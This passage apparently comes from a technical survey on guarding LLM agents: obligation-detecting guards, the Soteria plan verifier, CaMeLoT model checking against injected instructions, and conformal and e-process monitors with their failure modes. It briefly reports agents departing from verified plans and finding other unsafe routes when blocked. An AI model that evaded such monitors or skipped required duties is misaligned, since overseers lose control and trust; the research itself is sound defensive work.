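The researchers then trained their own 8-billion-parameter guard, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 synthetic runs. GPT-5.6-Sol first chose a task and the obligations to leave unfulfilled, then wrote a run to match, so the correct answer was known in advance. ObligationGuard found 57.52% of the obligations in ObligationBench. It gave a complete and correct list for 21.67% of the runs with obligations and raised a false alarm on about 11% of the runs without any.

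Part of this advantage may come from learning what GPT-5.6-Sol labels an obligation, because that model wrote the training data, drafted the benchmark's labels and judged whether answers matched them. A second experiment avoids this problem by using SusVibes' security tests to score the outcome.

In that experiment, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B attempted all 186 SusVibes tasks. When the agent first tried to finish, ObligationGuard read the run and listed what was missing, and the agent could then continue. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 6.5% (12 tasks) to 15.1% (28 tasks). A general reminder to recheck security raised it to 8.1%, and advice from Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 12.4%. The share of working solutions barely changed. Of the 39 solutions that worked but were insecure before ObligationGuard's advice, 16 became secure, 20 stayed insecure and three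 stopped working.

### When an omission becomes a violation

A guard could not have raised an alarm much earlier without risking a false one. While the invoice agent is still using the decrypted file, nothing shows whether it will delete the file later. Deleting the file is a liveness requirement, so a monitor that must never raise a false alarm has to wait until the agent can no longer delete it.

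In a finite run, finishing is itself a step that a monitor can check. Let $D_t$ be the set of open duties after step $t$. If a step creates the duties $N$ and fulfils the duties $F$, then

$$D_{t+1}=(D_t\cup N)\setminus F$$

Decrypting the backup adds a duty to $D_t$, and deleting the file removes it. The rule "the agent may finish only when $D_t$ is empty" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it by blocking the agent from finishing while any duty remains.

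A monitor that blocks the agent from finishing does not guarantee that the agent fulfils its duties. The agent may spend its remaining steps on something else, and the run can still end because the software crashes or the step limit is reached.

The required action may also have become impossible. Suppose an agent must copy a file to an archive and then compare the copy with the original. If it deletes the original before the comparison, nothing it does afterward can satisfy the rule, and a check at the end can only detect that the comparison is missing. To prevent this, a monitor would need to encode that the comparison requires the original, and check before every step whether the agent could still complete all its remaining required actions after taking it.

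Blocking a bad step can also leave the agent with no safe way to finish its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a study of transactional agents in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. According to the review, this result has not been replicated.

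Both problems are easier to solve if the agent writes a plan first. A program can then follow every path through the plan to its end before the agent calls any tool.

### A cancellation plan that omits a check

He, Desai and colleagues (2026) present a system that does this in *SOTERIA*. A language model writes the plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the task. Each edge carries at most one action, such as a tool call, and can have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true for a run to take that edge. A plan ends either in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where the agent cannot safely proceed.

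Every tool has a contract with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. For example, a payment tool's precondition might be that the amount is positive, and its postcondition might be that it returns a confirmation number.

In the researchers' main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123. A simplified policy allows this only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and has not yet flown any of the flights. The model writes this plan:

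1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the result is at most 24, cancel the reservation and end in "done".
4. Otherwise, end in "not permitted".

The plan has no step to check whether the customer has already flown. Soteria rejects it before any tool call and returns the failed rule to the planning model so the model can fix the plan.

To find such errors, for each state $s$ Soteria computes a formula $\Sigma(s)$ describing the values the plan's variables can have when a run reaches $s$. It then uses Dafny, an automatic program verifier, to check three properties for all possible values.

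The contract check ensures that every tool call meets the tool's precondition. If the plan calls tool $a$ with inputs $v$ on an edge with guard $g$, Dafny must prove

$$\Sigma(s)\wedge g\;\Rightarrow\;P_a(v)$$

where $P_a$ is the precondition.

The progress check ensures that a run cannot get stuck. Every state before the end must be reachable, and at least one of its outgoing guards must always be true:

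$$\Sigma(s)\;\Rightarrow\;g_1\vee\dots\vee g_n$$

In the cancellation plan, "at most 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a run would get stuck on a booking made exactly 24 hours earlier, and this check would fail.

For the policy check, Soteria adds an imaginary log of tool calls to the proof. The rule about flown flights is

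$$\forall c\in\mathrm{Cancel}\;\;\exists c'\in\mathrm{NoFlown}:\;c'\prec c\,\wedge\,\mathrm{res}(c')=\mathrm{res}(c)\,\wedge\,\mathrm{out}(c')=\text{true}$$

Each cancellation $c$ needs an earlier call $c'$ confirming that the customer had not flown any flight on the same reservation. This rule must hold at the end of every path, but on the path to "done" the log contains a cancellation and no such call, so the proof fails.

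Agent-C could have blocked this cancellation during the run, because the rule concerns only earlier calls. The policy check can also require later calls, because it examines the log at the end of each path. For example, one of Soteria's rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria accepts only plans without loops, and the progress check rules out dead ends, so every run that follows the plan reaches an end if each tool works as its contract specifies. A requirement that a call "eventually" happen then means that it must happen before the end of the path, which Dafny can check.

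Large plans are harder for a model to write correctly, so Soteria lets the model reuse verified sub-plans for standard procedures, such as refunds, and treats each sub-plan as a tool with its own contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

### Why a verified plan is not enough

A proof about a plan covers only the runs that follow it. In its usual mode, Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps but lets it call any tool. The agent can therefore look up a second reservation when a customer asks about it, even if the plan doesn't mention it, but it can also skip a required step. If the planning model uses up its retries without producing a fully verified plan, Soteria continues with the best partly verified one.

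Soteria therefore also uses a monitor, which checks every proposed call against the tool's precondition and the safety rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look for another route in the plan. It also stops the run if a tool's result violates its postcondition, because the proof relied on that postcondition.

He and colleagues measured what each part contributed on 50 airline tasks. Success again requires completing the task without breaking a rule.

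| System | GPT-5.4-mini conformance | GPT-5.4-mini success | Gemini 3 Flash conformance | Gemini 3 Flash success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With verification and sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

With verification and sub-plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in one run in five. Nearly all of its plans passed verification in the sub-plan test, so most of these violations probably occurred because the agent departed from its plan. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the calls in the plan, but this would block the harmless look-up of a second reservation.

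### Results on 207 tasks

The main tests covered airline customer service, retail customer service and 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks. Those 43 mostly involve files, documents and the command line. Soteria achieved 100% conformance on all three sets with all four models, while no other method exceeded 93%. The table gives Soteria's success rate, followed in brackets by the best rate among AgentSpec, two other guards and no guard.

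| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (50.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (36.0%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (56.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

Preventing violations explains only part of the gain for Claude Opus 4.6. Even when violations are ignored, it completed 64% of airline tasks without a guard and 88% with Soteria. The plan seems to have helped it decide when to act. In one retail task, the unguarded agent made 11 calls to gather information and then passed the customer to a human. With a plan, it completed the requested exchange.

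Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 Toolathlon tasks but broke a rule in eight of them, leaving five successes. With Soteria, it completed eight tasks and broke no rules in them. Soteria is clearly better if every rule matters, but a user who cared only about completing tasks would have been better off without a guard.

Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is also uncertain for GPT-5.4-mini. In five repeated airline tests with fewer planning retries, Soteria averaged a 50.8% success rate and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. He et al. did not test Agent-C, which had also reached full conformance on similar tasks.

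Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message, which is expensive. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without a guard. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria reduced the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

### How far the tests cover duties

These results provide little evidence about obligations. Only two of Soteria's 98 rules require a later action, and both apply to Toolathlon. One requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and the other requires the same after editing it. The monitor cannot enforce these rules by blocking the write, so it checks them when the task ends. The tested runs had no violations of these two rules or the safety rules, but the monitor's design ensures this only for the safety rules. An agent can also satisfy the read-back rules and still overlook an error in the file.

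*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tests duties more directly. It extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a plan in a restricted form of Python, while a second model without access to tools reads untrusted text. CaMeL checks each tool call as it occurs, and CaMeLoT adds a model checker, a program that examines every path through the plan before execution.

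Their example is an agent that handles security alerts. If it opens an incident ticket, it must eventually resolve the incident or escalate it to a specialist team:

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\mathrm{open}\Rightarrow\mathbf{AF}(\mathrm{resolve}\vee\mathrm{escalate})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "at some point on every path from here".

The researchers wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants. CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans, including one that left a ticket open and one that never isolated the affected computer. A simplified version of CaMeL's checks on single calls caught only the one that passed an untrusted address to a tool. The researchers had designed the rules to go beyond checks on single calls, so the comparison illustrates how the two approaches differ but doesn't show how often real agents make these mistakes.

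CaMeL's software runs the plan that CaMeLoT has checked, so the agent cannot depart from it, unlike in Soteria. But CaMeLoT models the plan coarsely. It ignores the conditions on branches and loops and treats every branch as possible, so it can reject a safe plan. It also records only that the plan calls a tool, so a call that failed to resolve the incident would still satisfy the ticket rule. Six of the 28 CaMeL policies that Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce depend on facts known only during a run, such as who can currently read a shared file.

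*Agentproof* (2026) also checks agent workflows before they run. It finds dead ends and unreachable exits, but its rule language covers only safety properties and cannot express the ticket rule.

### Where the rules come from

Soteria can check only the duties that somebody has written down. A language model drafted its rules from the policy documents, and He et al. then checked them by hand and added missing ones, which took a few hours per benchmark. While auditing their results, they corrected wrongly encoded rules and added others. The 100% conformance figure therefore measures conformance to rules that they revised after looking at results, and they used the same rules to enforce the policy and to score the runs.

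The final list still has at least one gap. The airline pays $100 per passenger in compensation for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. Soteria's rule allows either amount regardless of what happened to the flight, and a separate rule requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore pay $100 per passenger for a delay and still have a perfect conformance score.

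Language models are not yet reliable enough to write such rules alone. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. CaMeLoT makes the task easier by letting the model choose from ten types of requirement, and ordinary software then converts the choices into logic. With this method, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the required state-changing actions in 85 of 97 benchmark tasks.

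Soteria and CaMeLoT would not have helped much with Rdiffweb, because their rules cover the agent's tool calls and the missing expiry check was a flaw in the code it wrote. A plan to edit the login code, run the tests and finish could satisfy every rule about tool calls and still produce the same flaw. ObligationGuard can detect such a flaw without a written rule. In one SusVibes task, it prompted the agent to reject expired sessions, and the agent added the check. But it misses more than 40% of obligations, so an empty list does not show that the work is complete.

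## Statistical certificates for whole outputs and long runs

A guard like ObligationGuard makes mistakes, but a developer can measure how often it fails on complete runs and choose a setting with a known error rate. Conformal risk control, a statistical method for doing this, treats each finished output as a single case, so it needs no assumptions about how the tokens or steps inside it depend on one another.

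### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an insurer's language model answers customers' questions, and another program gives each finished answer a confidence score. The insurer releases answers that score at least $\lambda$ and passes the other questions to its staff. The loss $L$ is 1 if the system releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove that this procedure keeps the expected loss at or below a chosen level $\alpha$:

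1. Let the model answer $n$ past questions, and score the answers.
2. Have people label each answer right or wrong. These labelled cases are the calibration set.
3. For each possible threshold, add up the losses it would have caused.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha$$

With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the losses can total at most 4, so the insurer picks the lowest threshold that would have released no more than four wrong answers. With fewer than 19 questions, even releasing no wrong answers is not enough, because the added 1 alone puts the left side above 5%.

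The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the next question, whose answer nobody has checked. If someone could see that question's actual loss, they could choose the lowest threshold at which the 100 losses average at most 5%. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new one is as likely to be a failure as any other, so its expected loss is at most 5%. The real procedure uses the worst case instead of the actual loss, so its threshold is at least as high. A higher threshold never releases more wrong answers, so the bound still holds.

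This last step requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies the same argument to agents. Complete runs must be exchangeable, but the actions within a run may depend on each other in any way. If the loss is 1 whenever a run leaks data at any point, the certificate covers the whole run directly.

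Separate certificates for each step are weaker than one certificate for the whole chain. Li notes in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) that, because of the union bound, a 10% limit for a three-step chain leaves only about 3.3% for each step. Splitting the limit is still useful when the steps come from different suppliers and nobody can calibrate them together.

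### What the average leaves out

The 5% is an average over the new question and the choice of calibration questions, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. The insurer has only one calibration set, which may by chance make the model look more reliable than it is. If the model is wrong much more than 5% of the time without a threshold, about 44% of 99-question calibration sets produce a threshold with a true failure rate above 5%, and 2.5% produce one with a rate above 10%.

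A stronger guarantee keeps the true failure rate below $\alpha$ for all but a small share $\delta$ of calibration sets. For $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$ and 99 calibration questions, it allows one wrong answer instead of four.

Neither version guarantees anything about a particular question. A system that fails on 1% of easy questions and 41% of hard ones has an average failure rate of 5% if one question in ten is hard. The average also includes questions that the insurer passed to its staff, so if the insurer releases only half the answers, up to 10% of the released ones may be wrong.

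The choice of loss can also hide failures. Suppose an agent's tool calls each have 20 fields, and the loss is the share of fields that are wrong. An agent that always sends money to the wrong recipient but fills in every other field correctly has a loss of only 5%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate threshold and risk limit for each type of field, such as a recipient or a message body.

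The guarantee also disappears when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Li tested this with conformal prediction, the older method that risk control generalizes. It returns a set of labels meant to contain the right one. Li calibrated classifiers on one collection of network traffic and used them on another. In all 12 tests, every set missed the right label, even where the classifier's top guess was right 78% of the time. Almost all the sets were empty, so an operator would have noticed the problem. An attacker who looks for wrong answers with high confidence scores also breaks exchangeability, probably without such an obvious sign.

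### When certification is out of reach

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a limit on the average loss of released outputs alone. This limit can force a system to withhold many outputs. Let $\mu$ be the model's average loss before any filtering, and let $p$ be the share of outputs the system releases. Released outputs have an average loss of at most $\alpha$, and withheld ones have a loss of at most 1, so

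$$\mu\le\alpha p+(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad 1-p\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If the model's average loss is 24% and the target for released outputs is 10%, the system must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs. No confidence score or statistical technique can avoid this. A score reaches the minimum only if every withheld output is completely wrong, so real systems usually have to withhold more.

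Even below this limit, a certificate needs enough data. Kotte compares three ways to show with 90% confidence that the released outputs meet the target. The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a safety margin to the observed loss $\hat R$ of the $n$ calibration outputs that pass the threshold:

$$\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\;\le\;\alpha$$

Suppose 200 outputs pass the threshold and four of them are wrong. With $\delta = 0.1$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 10.7%, just above a 10% target. Bernstein's inequality also accounts for how much the losses vary, which is little here, so it gives 7.9% and certifies the threshold. If 40 of the 200 were wrong, Hoeffding would give 28.7% and Bernstein 30.4%, so only Hoeffding would certify a 30% target. The third method, explained below, uses betting.

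The experiments used six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on tasks such as finding names in text, answering questions and extracting data as JSON. At targets of 5% to 20%, the Hoeffding method certified 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the Bernstein method certified 72, and the betting method certified 80. All certified combinations met their targets on the test data.

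Most combinations failed because the models were wrong too often. On one set of questions they were wrong 80% of the time, so a system with a 10% error target would have to withhold at least 78% of the answers. On JSON extraction, the average loss was 3.3% and certification was much easier. More accurate models would allow more tasks to be certified, while a tighter bound helps only where the target is already achievable.

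Kotte also calibrated systems on one dataset and used them on another, with a 10% loss target. The released outputs missed the target in 14 of 16 tests. Adaptive conformal inference, an existing method that adjusts the threshold during use, did not reduce that number. The models' average loss on the new data was 40% to 84%, so even an ideal system would have had to withhold 33% to 82% of the outputs.

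A monitor that also received feedback on whether the withheld outputs were right never missed the target in these tests. Kotte proves that without this extra feedback, no method that ever releases an output can guarantee the target if the data can change arbitrarily. An insurer that checks only the answers it sends to customers, for example, lacks this feedback.

### Calibrating the generator

Some earlier methods meet a risk target by deleting doubtful claims from finished answers. A biography can still be useful after these deletions, but a mathematical solution may be worthless without one of its steps. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, instead change which complete answers the model is likely to give.

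Another language model scores each claim in an answer, assuming that the earlier claims are correct, and the product of these scores is the answer's score. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 give about 0.68. If the scores were exact conditional probabilities, the chain rule would make this product the probability that the whole answer is correct. The scores are not exact, so the method uses labelled data to choose a threshold $\tau$. The sampler then draws only from answers that score at least $\tau$ and keeps their relative probabilities, as ideal grammar-constrained decoding does.

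For some prompts, no answer may pass. The researchers therefore add a refusal, such as "I don't know", which always passes and has a fixed probability $\beta$ before filtering. If a share $s$ of the model's answers pass, the chance of a refusal is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+(1-\beta)s}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the chance of refusal is 18% if half the answers pass, 69% if one in 20 passes, and 100% if none do. Refusals therefore concentrate on prompts the model handles badly.

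To choose $\tau$, the researchers draw 20 answers to each calibration prompt, label them, and calculate the expected loss at every threshold. A stricter threshold can raise this loss because it may remove a correct answer and leave wrong ones. They therefore replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one, and apply the usual conformal rule.

If the system also draws 20 new answers to each new prompt and chooses among the refusal and the answers that pass, the guarantee holds exactly. If it instead samples from all the model's possible answers, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of calibration answers per prompt grows.

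In tests with Llama-3.3-70B on biographies and mathematics problems, the new method and a deletion method both met their targets. When the target required at least 60% of answers to be correct, deletion left many mathematical solutions incomplete. With the new method, solutions that were not refusals became more complete as the target rose.

The results for biographies were less clear. An AI judge preferred the new method's biographies when refusals were excluded, but when they were included, it preferred heavily edited biographies to refusals. Among biographies that were not refusals, the new method's were also slightly less likely to be error-free. Both methods can meet the same limit on average while giving users quite different answers.

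### Testing after every step

Choosing a threshold for finished outputs does not help someone who wants to stop a bad run early. Suppose a monitor tests a run after every step and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is

$$1-0.95^{100}=99.4\%$$

Running each test at 0.05% would keep the total below 5%, but it would make real problems much harder to detect, and the developer would have to know the maximum number of steps in advance.

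An e-process avoids both problems by carrying evidence forward from step to step. It works like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or unfavourable as long as nothing is wrong. The wealth $E_t$ starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the hypothesis under test is true, the average wealth after the next step, given everything so far, is no higher than the current wealth. Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once, then gives

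$$P\big(E_t\ge 1/\alpha\text{ at some step }t\big)\;\le\;\alpha$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. A gambler who stops at 20 in such a game has an average wealth of at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that this bound holds no matter when or why monitoring stops.

Suppose the hypothesis is that each output fails a check with probability at most 5%, whatever happened before. The monitor multiplies its wealth by 4.8 after a failure and by 0.8 after a pass. At a failure rate of exactly 5%, the average factor is $0.05\times4.8+0.95\times0.8=1$, so the monitor's expected wealth stays the same.

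| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Wealth | 0.80 | 0.64 | 3.07 | 2.46 | 11.80 | 9.44 | 7.55 | 36.24 |

The third failure takes the wealth past 20, so the monitor raises an alarm after eight outputs. If the true failure rate were 20%, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 22 outputs. The outputs need not be independent, but the monitor must set each bet before it receives the result.

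In practice, the false-alarm rate is often lower than the bound. If only 2% of outputs fail, the average factor in this example is 0.88 and the wealth tends to shrink. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives an exact formula that accounts for this effect and the other reasons the bound is loose over a limited number of steps.

### Monitors for agent runs

The simple bet above needs a clear pass or fail after each step, but an agent's monitor often has only a verifier's score. In *E-valuator* (2025), Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues divide the likelihood of the scores so far in unsuccessful runs by their likelihood in successful ones. If the current run will succeed, this ratio is an e-process. It equals the current odds of failure divided by the initial odds. If 20% of runs fail, the initial odds are 1 to 4. If the scores then raise the chance of failure to 80%,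 the odds become 4 to 1 and the ratio is 16. With a 5% false-alarm limit, the monitor needs a ratio of 20 to raise an alarm, which in this example means an 83% chance of failure.

The true ratio is unknown, so the researchers estimate it from a few hundred labelled runs. Ville's inequality does not apply to an estimate with errors, so they calibrate the alarm threshold on the highest estimated ratio in each successful run. The false-alarm limit then holds even if the estimates are poor. Value-filtered decoding similarly uses the lowest estimate in each safe answer.

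On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the false-alarm limit was 40%. The monitor caught 78% of failing runs and raised false alarms on 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's score directly caught 84% but raised false alarms on 60%. A threshold based on Ville's inequality with estimated ratios also caught 84%, with false alarms on 41%, slightly over the limit.

A simpler monitor can work about as well. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a monitor that raises an alarm when the verifier's score first falls below a single threshold, which they calibrate on whole sequences. On mathematics problems, it caught somewhat fewer wrong solutions than the ratio-based monitors but much earlier, after about half the steps. A version of E-valuator based on Ville's inequality exceeded its limit at the 5% and 10% settings for one of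 the two models, probably because of errors in the estimated ratios.

The quality of the score had a larger effect. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors using a trained verifier caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while those using the model's own token probabilities caught about half.

### Releasing answers under a running limit

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital with a stricter requirement. Its assistant answers clinical questions, and a rule-based verifier checks doses, contraindications and citations. At most 5% of the released answers may fail the check, and this limit applies at all times, not just on average over the year. The hospital also retrains the model every week, so old calibration data may no longer be exchangeable with new answers.

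Their method considers 15 possible confidence thresholds and keeps a separate e-process for each. Each e-process tests the hypothesis that its threshold is unsafe, so its wealth grows when the answers that threshold would release pass the check. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.025 after a pass and by 0.525 after a failure, which is fair at a failure rate of 5%. With this bet, reaching the wealth of 20 required for a single threshold takes about 120 passes in a row, and each failure cancels the gain from about 26 passes. Testing 15 thresholds at once raises the requirement to 300, which takes about 230 passes in a row. The system releases answers using the most permissive threshold that has reached the requirement, and releases nothing until one has.

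The theorem guarantees slightly less than the hospital's contract requires. It bounds the share of failures among released answers by $\alpha$ plus a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of released answers. At $N = 400$, $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.05, equal to the hospital's limit, and the margin is roughly a constant multiple of that. The proof also assumes that answers with higher confidence are at least as likely to pass and that the set of safe thresholds is fairly stable.

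In simulated deployments on eight sets of medical, legal, financial and other questions, the new method stayed within its limit in all 480 streams. A competing method designed for changing data exceeded the limit in 142. Standard conformal risk control also stayed within it, but released no answers in 26 of 48 settings. In the main comparison, the new method released about 53% of answers on average. The limit for the four medical sets in that comparison was 20%, four times the hospital's limit.

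Khosravi and Huo also rearranged the questions in 16 ways intended to mislead the methods. Their own method still had no violations, but in nine of the 16 cases it released nothing, which is safe for patients but doesn't help the hospital.

The method is most useful when the verifier's result arrives after the decision to release an answer. If the hospital could run the check first, it could withhold every answer that failed. In either case, the certificate covers only what the verifier checks, so a harmful answer that passes all the rules counts as a success.

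### Enough information, not truth

In *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) use the same tools to decide when a model has written enough. They compare the full model with a deliberately weakened version, such as the same model without its retrieved documents. If the full model gives the next token a probability of 0.6 and the weakened one gives it 0.1, the "information lift" is $\ln 6$, or about 1.8. The system stops writing when an e-process based on this lift reaches its threshold.

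The certificate concerns whether the answer has enough information, not whether it is true. In the tests, stopping counted as premature if the answer at that point differed from the model's eventual answer, or if the text broke off mid-sentence. A model that settles on a wrong answer early can therefore receive a valid certificate. Between 13.2% and 22.7% of the high-lift answers were wrong, depending on the dataset. Adding a simple correctness check and waiting for the end of a sentence reduced the average from 18.5% to 10.9%.

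Even the guarantee of sufficiency is uncertain. The proof treats the accumulated evidence as an e-process relative to each text's own expected lift. By Ville's inequality, the evidence would then reach the threshold in at most 10% of texts at the 10% setting, but the rule is meant to stop far more often than that. The measured results are therefore better evidence than the theorem. On school mathematics problems, 8.3% of stops were premature, within the 10% target, but the figure was 12.4% without a deliberate overestimate of the lift's variance.

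### How many runs a rare failure takes

A 5% limit is far too loose for an agent that can delete a company's records, and certifying a much lower failure rate takes many more runs. If an agent fails in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 4.9\%$$

If 300 runs produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At that confidence level, $n$ runs without a failure give an upper limit of about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, establishing a 1% limit takes 473 runs instead of 299.

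E-processes also need at least 299 successes. The most aggressive bet against a failure rate of 1% or more multiplies the wealth by $1/0.99$ after each success and loses everything at the first failure, so the wealth first reaches 20 after 299 successes. A tester can check the results after every run without weakening the guarantee, but cannot finish sooner.

The runs must also be independent and resemble future use, and a new version of the model needs new tests. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives much less information about performance on new tasks than running 300 different tasks once. This is one reason 99% time horizons are hard to estimate.

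Counting steps instead of runs does not help either. If each of the 300 runs has 100 steps, the tester has seen 30,000 steps without a failure. Even if all those steps were independent, this would limit the failure rate per step to about 0.01%. By the union bound, a new run of 100 steps could still fail with probability up to 1%, the same limit the 300 runs gave directly.
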